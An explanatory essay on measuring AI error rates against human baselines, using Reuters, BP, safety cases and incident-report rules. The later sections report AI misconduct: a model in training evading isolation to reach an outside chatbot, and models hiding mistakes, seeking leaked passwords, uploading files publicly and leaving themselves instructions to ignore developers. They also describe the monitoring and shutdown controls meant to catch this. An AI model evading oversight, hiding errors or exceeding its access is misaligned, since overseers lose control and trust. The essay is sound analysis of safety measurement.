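Simon Robinson, executive editor of the news agency Reuters, said that Reuters would not use an AI tool to produce news unless the tool's average error rate was lower than that of people doing the same task (Kahn, 2025, *Companies want AI to be better than the average human*). Applying this rule requires measuring both error rates. Robinson gave translation as an example, saying that software now makes fewer errors on average than human translators, but Kahn gives no figures for this.

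Reuters has published figures for a different tool, which writes bullet-point summaries of news stories. Schulz (2025), in *Iterative AI solution development and evaluation*, describes how three editors judged summaries of 28 stories:

| Judged to be | Human summaries | AI, first version | AI, later version (short summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 82% | 91% | 100% |
| Well attributed | 90% | 85% | 91% |
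| Unbiased | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Complete | 32% | 65% | Not given |

The first version was more accurate than people but worse at attributing statements to their sources, so whether it had a lower average error rate depends on how much each kind of error counts. The sample was also small. If the figures rest on 84 independent judgements (28 stories, each judged by three editors), the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point difference in accuracy runs from about −1 to 19 points.

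The later version exceeded the human score for attribution, but Reuters had changed the criteria by then, and Schulz gives no new human scores. The completeness scores are unfair to people, partly because human writers left out what was already in the headline. When journalists tried the AI tool, they complained that its first bullet point repeated the headline, and Reuters changed the tool to stop this.

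These results are still a much better baseline than most companies have. But they cover the tool's drafts, and Ramachandran writes in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists* that journalists edit and check those drafts before publication. To find out whether readers now see fewer errors, Reuters would have to compare summaries published before and after the change.

A better average may not be enough where mistakes are dangerous. Kahn describes how the oil company BP gave a language model the exam its safety engineers must pass. The model scored 92%, above the human average, but BP's team worried about the other 8%. They didn't know why the model had missed those questions or how often people would have missed them. BP could probably work out the human error rate on those questions from its engineers' old exam papers, if it kept them. If nearly every engineer gets them right, the model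 is worse than the engineers on those questions despite its higher average.

### Should people ignore unmeasured claims?

Nobody can refute a claim that an AI is "better than humans" if the claim doesn't define failure or name a comparison group. If a critic finds a task at which people do better, the claimant can reply that they meant another task or less skilled people. The claimant can also choose the most flattering measure, such as errors per answer instead of errors per question.

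The critic also has the expense of hiring people, setting tasks and paying graders, while the developer already has the system's logs and usually far more money. It seems fair to expect whoever makes the claim to provide the evidence, especially if they sell the product. Amodei called his remark a suspicion, but both news reports left that out of their headlines.

But refusing every unmeasured comparison favours current human practice, whose failures usually go uncounted too. Before the test, Reuters may not have known that its editors would find 18% of its human-written summaries less than fully accurate. Someone who insists without data that people are safer is making the same kind of claim as Amodei.

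Ignorance about human error isn't evidence in favour of people. But the worst failures of a long-established practice have had years to come to light, and employers have built checks around them. A new system has no such history. A missing baseline therefore shouldn't rule out a small trial that the company can easily reverse, such as AI drafts that an editor checks, but it is a good reason not to let a system run a refinery.

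A developer can also state how often people would have to fail for its system to be better than they are. If the system fails 3 times per million tasks, people would have to fail more often than that. A calculator can be said to make fewer arithmetic errors than a clerk without a trial, because any plausible error rate for the clerk is higher than the calculator's. When some plausible human rates are above the system's rate and others are below it, the developer doesn't know which is better and shouldn't claim to.

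### When a lower failure rate means more failures

Suppose a company's staff handle 10,000 tasks a year and fail at 2 per 1,000, or 20 failures a year. An AI system fails at 1 per 1,000, but it is so cheap that the company uses it for a million tasks a year. The company now has 1,000 failures a year, 50 times as many as before, although the rate ratio is 0.5.

On the 10,000 tasks that people used to do, the AI system has reduced failures from 20 to 10. The other 990 failures come from 990,000 tasks that nobody did before. Without the system, nobody would do those tasks, so the human failure rate is irrelevant to them. They are worth doing if the benefit of 999 successes outweighs the harm of one failure.

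Both effects appear at Reuters. Ramachandran says that AI now writes bullet points for 94% of major stories, whereas only 33% had them before. At the accuracy rates in the first test, 100 major stories would have had about 6 flawed human summaries before and about 8 flawed AI drafts after. At the later version's 97% accuracy on long summaries, about 3 of the AI drafts would be flawed. Reuters has also used AI to extend its earnings coverage to more than 3,600 additional companies, for which clients would otherwise have had no Reuters summary.

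The benefits of the extra tasks should count when the tasks are useful and the people exposed to the failures share in those benefits or have accepted the risk, but they count for much less when outsiders bear the harm. If the million tasks are debt-collection letters and 1,000 go to people who owe nothing, the company's savings don't help those 1,000 people. Each failure can also do more damage as volume rises, because an appeals office that can correct 20 errors a year will struggle with 1,000.

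### A fixed limit on harm

The company could avoid the comparison with people by setting a limit on total failures. With a limit of 20 a year, a system that fails once per 1,000 tasks could handle only 20,000 tasks a year. To handle a million, it would have to fail no more than once per 50,000 tasks. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 150,000 tasks without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

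The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from the Princeton project behind the reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues, recommends minimum scores for consistency and safety before a company deploys an agent. The minimum would be higher for an agent that acts alone than for one whose work people review. The higher minimum is sensible because a person can catch a coding assistant's mistakes but may see a database agent's mistakes only after the damage is done.

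For catastrophes, developers need a limit on severity as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident. A threshold like this defines which outcomes are severe enough to count, but a limit on risk also needs a maximum probability, which is much harder to set and verify.

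The company's limit on failures is hard to justify. If it chooses 20 because its staff used to cause 20, it is still relying on a human baseline. If it chooses zero, it may reject a system that would have prevented harm. The company should set the limit before seeing the results. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk-management work before a model's final training run.

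### Comparison with the previous version

Developers can usually compare a new version with the old one, because they have the old version's records and can send the same tasks to both. The new version is not always more reliable. According to BusinessGhana's copy of the TechCrunch report, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the company's previous reasoning models. Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that agents' reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while their accuracy rose steadily.

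Comparing a system with its previous version is good for catching a faulty update, but a system can improve with every version and still be worse than people. It can also get worse through a series of small steps. If a developer accepts any version whose failure rate is no more than 10% higher than the last one's, five updates could raise the rate by 61%.

If one version of a system has been validly compared with people, later versions can be compared with people indirectly. If version 1 fails half as often as people, and version 2 fails 0.8 times as often as version 1, then version 2 should fail 0.4 times as often as people. The tasks and the definition of failure have to stay the same, and the uncertainty grows with each added comparison.

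### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case doesn't need a human baseline, because it can argue that a system can't reach anything dangerous, or that someone would stop it in time.

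OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the material for such an argument. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it in detail. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's own good behaviour to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it.

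An argument of this kind can turn out to be wrong in a specific place, unlike a vague comparison with people. OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 that isolation alone would not contain its strongest models. On September 20, a model in training got around the isolation again and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, a person began checking 3 minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

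OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Those 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order, which could be much longer. OpenAI also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which should remove most of that delay if the detection works. Outsiders could test both claims without knowing human failure rates.

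The main danger is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document written merely to approve a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases risk this because they concentrate on tests shortly before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of the safety case. They also discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence than on arguing for a conclusion.

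OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* partly answers the complaint about timing, since it calls for safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. For now, OpenAI's documents are better evidence of which precautions it takes than of how much risk remains.

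### Incident reports

Incident reports show what kinds of failure are possible, but they rarely include enough information to calculate a failure rate. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases in which models hid mistakes, looked for leaked passwords to online services or uploaded files to public websites. In one case, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had left itself instructions, such as to ignore messages from developers. Fried and Sabin don't give the total number of summaries, so we can't tell how often this happened.

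OpenAI also introduced a procedure under which any employee can flag a suspected incident. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. This improves openness, but it will probably increase the number of reported incidents even if the models behave no worse.

A report under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, requires the first three. Neither list includes how much people had used the model, so researchers may be unable to calculate failure rates from the reports. Missing mileage causes the same problem for most driverless-car companies. Regulators could fix much of this by asking for the number of sessions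 in which the same failure could have occurred.

### Building a baseline in time

The simplest way to get a human baseline is to record people's work before automating it. The employer needs to count every task, note its type and difficulty, and define failure in a way that also applies to the AI system. A second person should check a random sample, because otherwise the record will contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The recording has to start early, since workers who don't use AI are becoming hard to find.

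A year of recording human tasks may not be long enough. In the company with 10,000 tasks a year, the 20 human failures give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 failures per 1,000 tasks. To have an 80% chance of showing that a system with a rate of 1 per 1,000 is better, the company would need about 16,000 human tasks, even if it knew the system's rate exactly. It would have to start recording more than a year and a half before the switch.

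Alternatively, the company can run the system silently on the same cases people handle and act only on the human answers, so the system's mistakes harm nobody. Suppose the answers differ in 300 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers who don't know whose answer is whose find the person wrong in 180 and the system wrong in 120. In those cases, the ratio of system errors to human errors is 0.67. If both also gave the same wrong answer in another 200 cases, the overall ratio is 320/380, or 0.84. The reviewers therefore need to check a sample of the cases where the two agreed.

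Silent running works well for reading scans or translating documents, where the system's answer doesn't change the scan or document, but badly for a coding agent, because each command affects the results it has to work with next. In lending, silent running doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Random assignment avoids these problems because the system's decisions take effect, but its failures can then hurt people. A company can begin with cases where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and have someone review the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1 and 2 failures per 1,000, it would need about 23,500 tasks in each group. A system that handles a million tasks a year would finish its share in nine days, while the staff would need more than two years. The company could shorten the trial by giving the staff only tasks that count towards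 it and by pooling results with other employers that do the same work.
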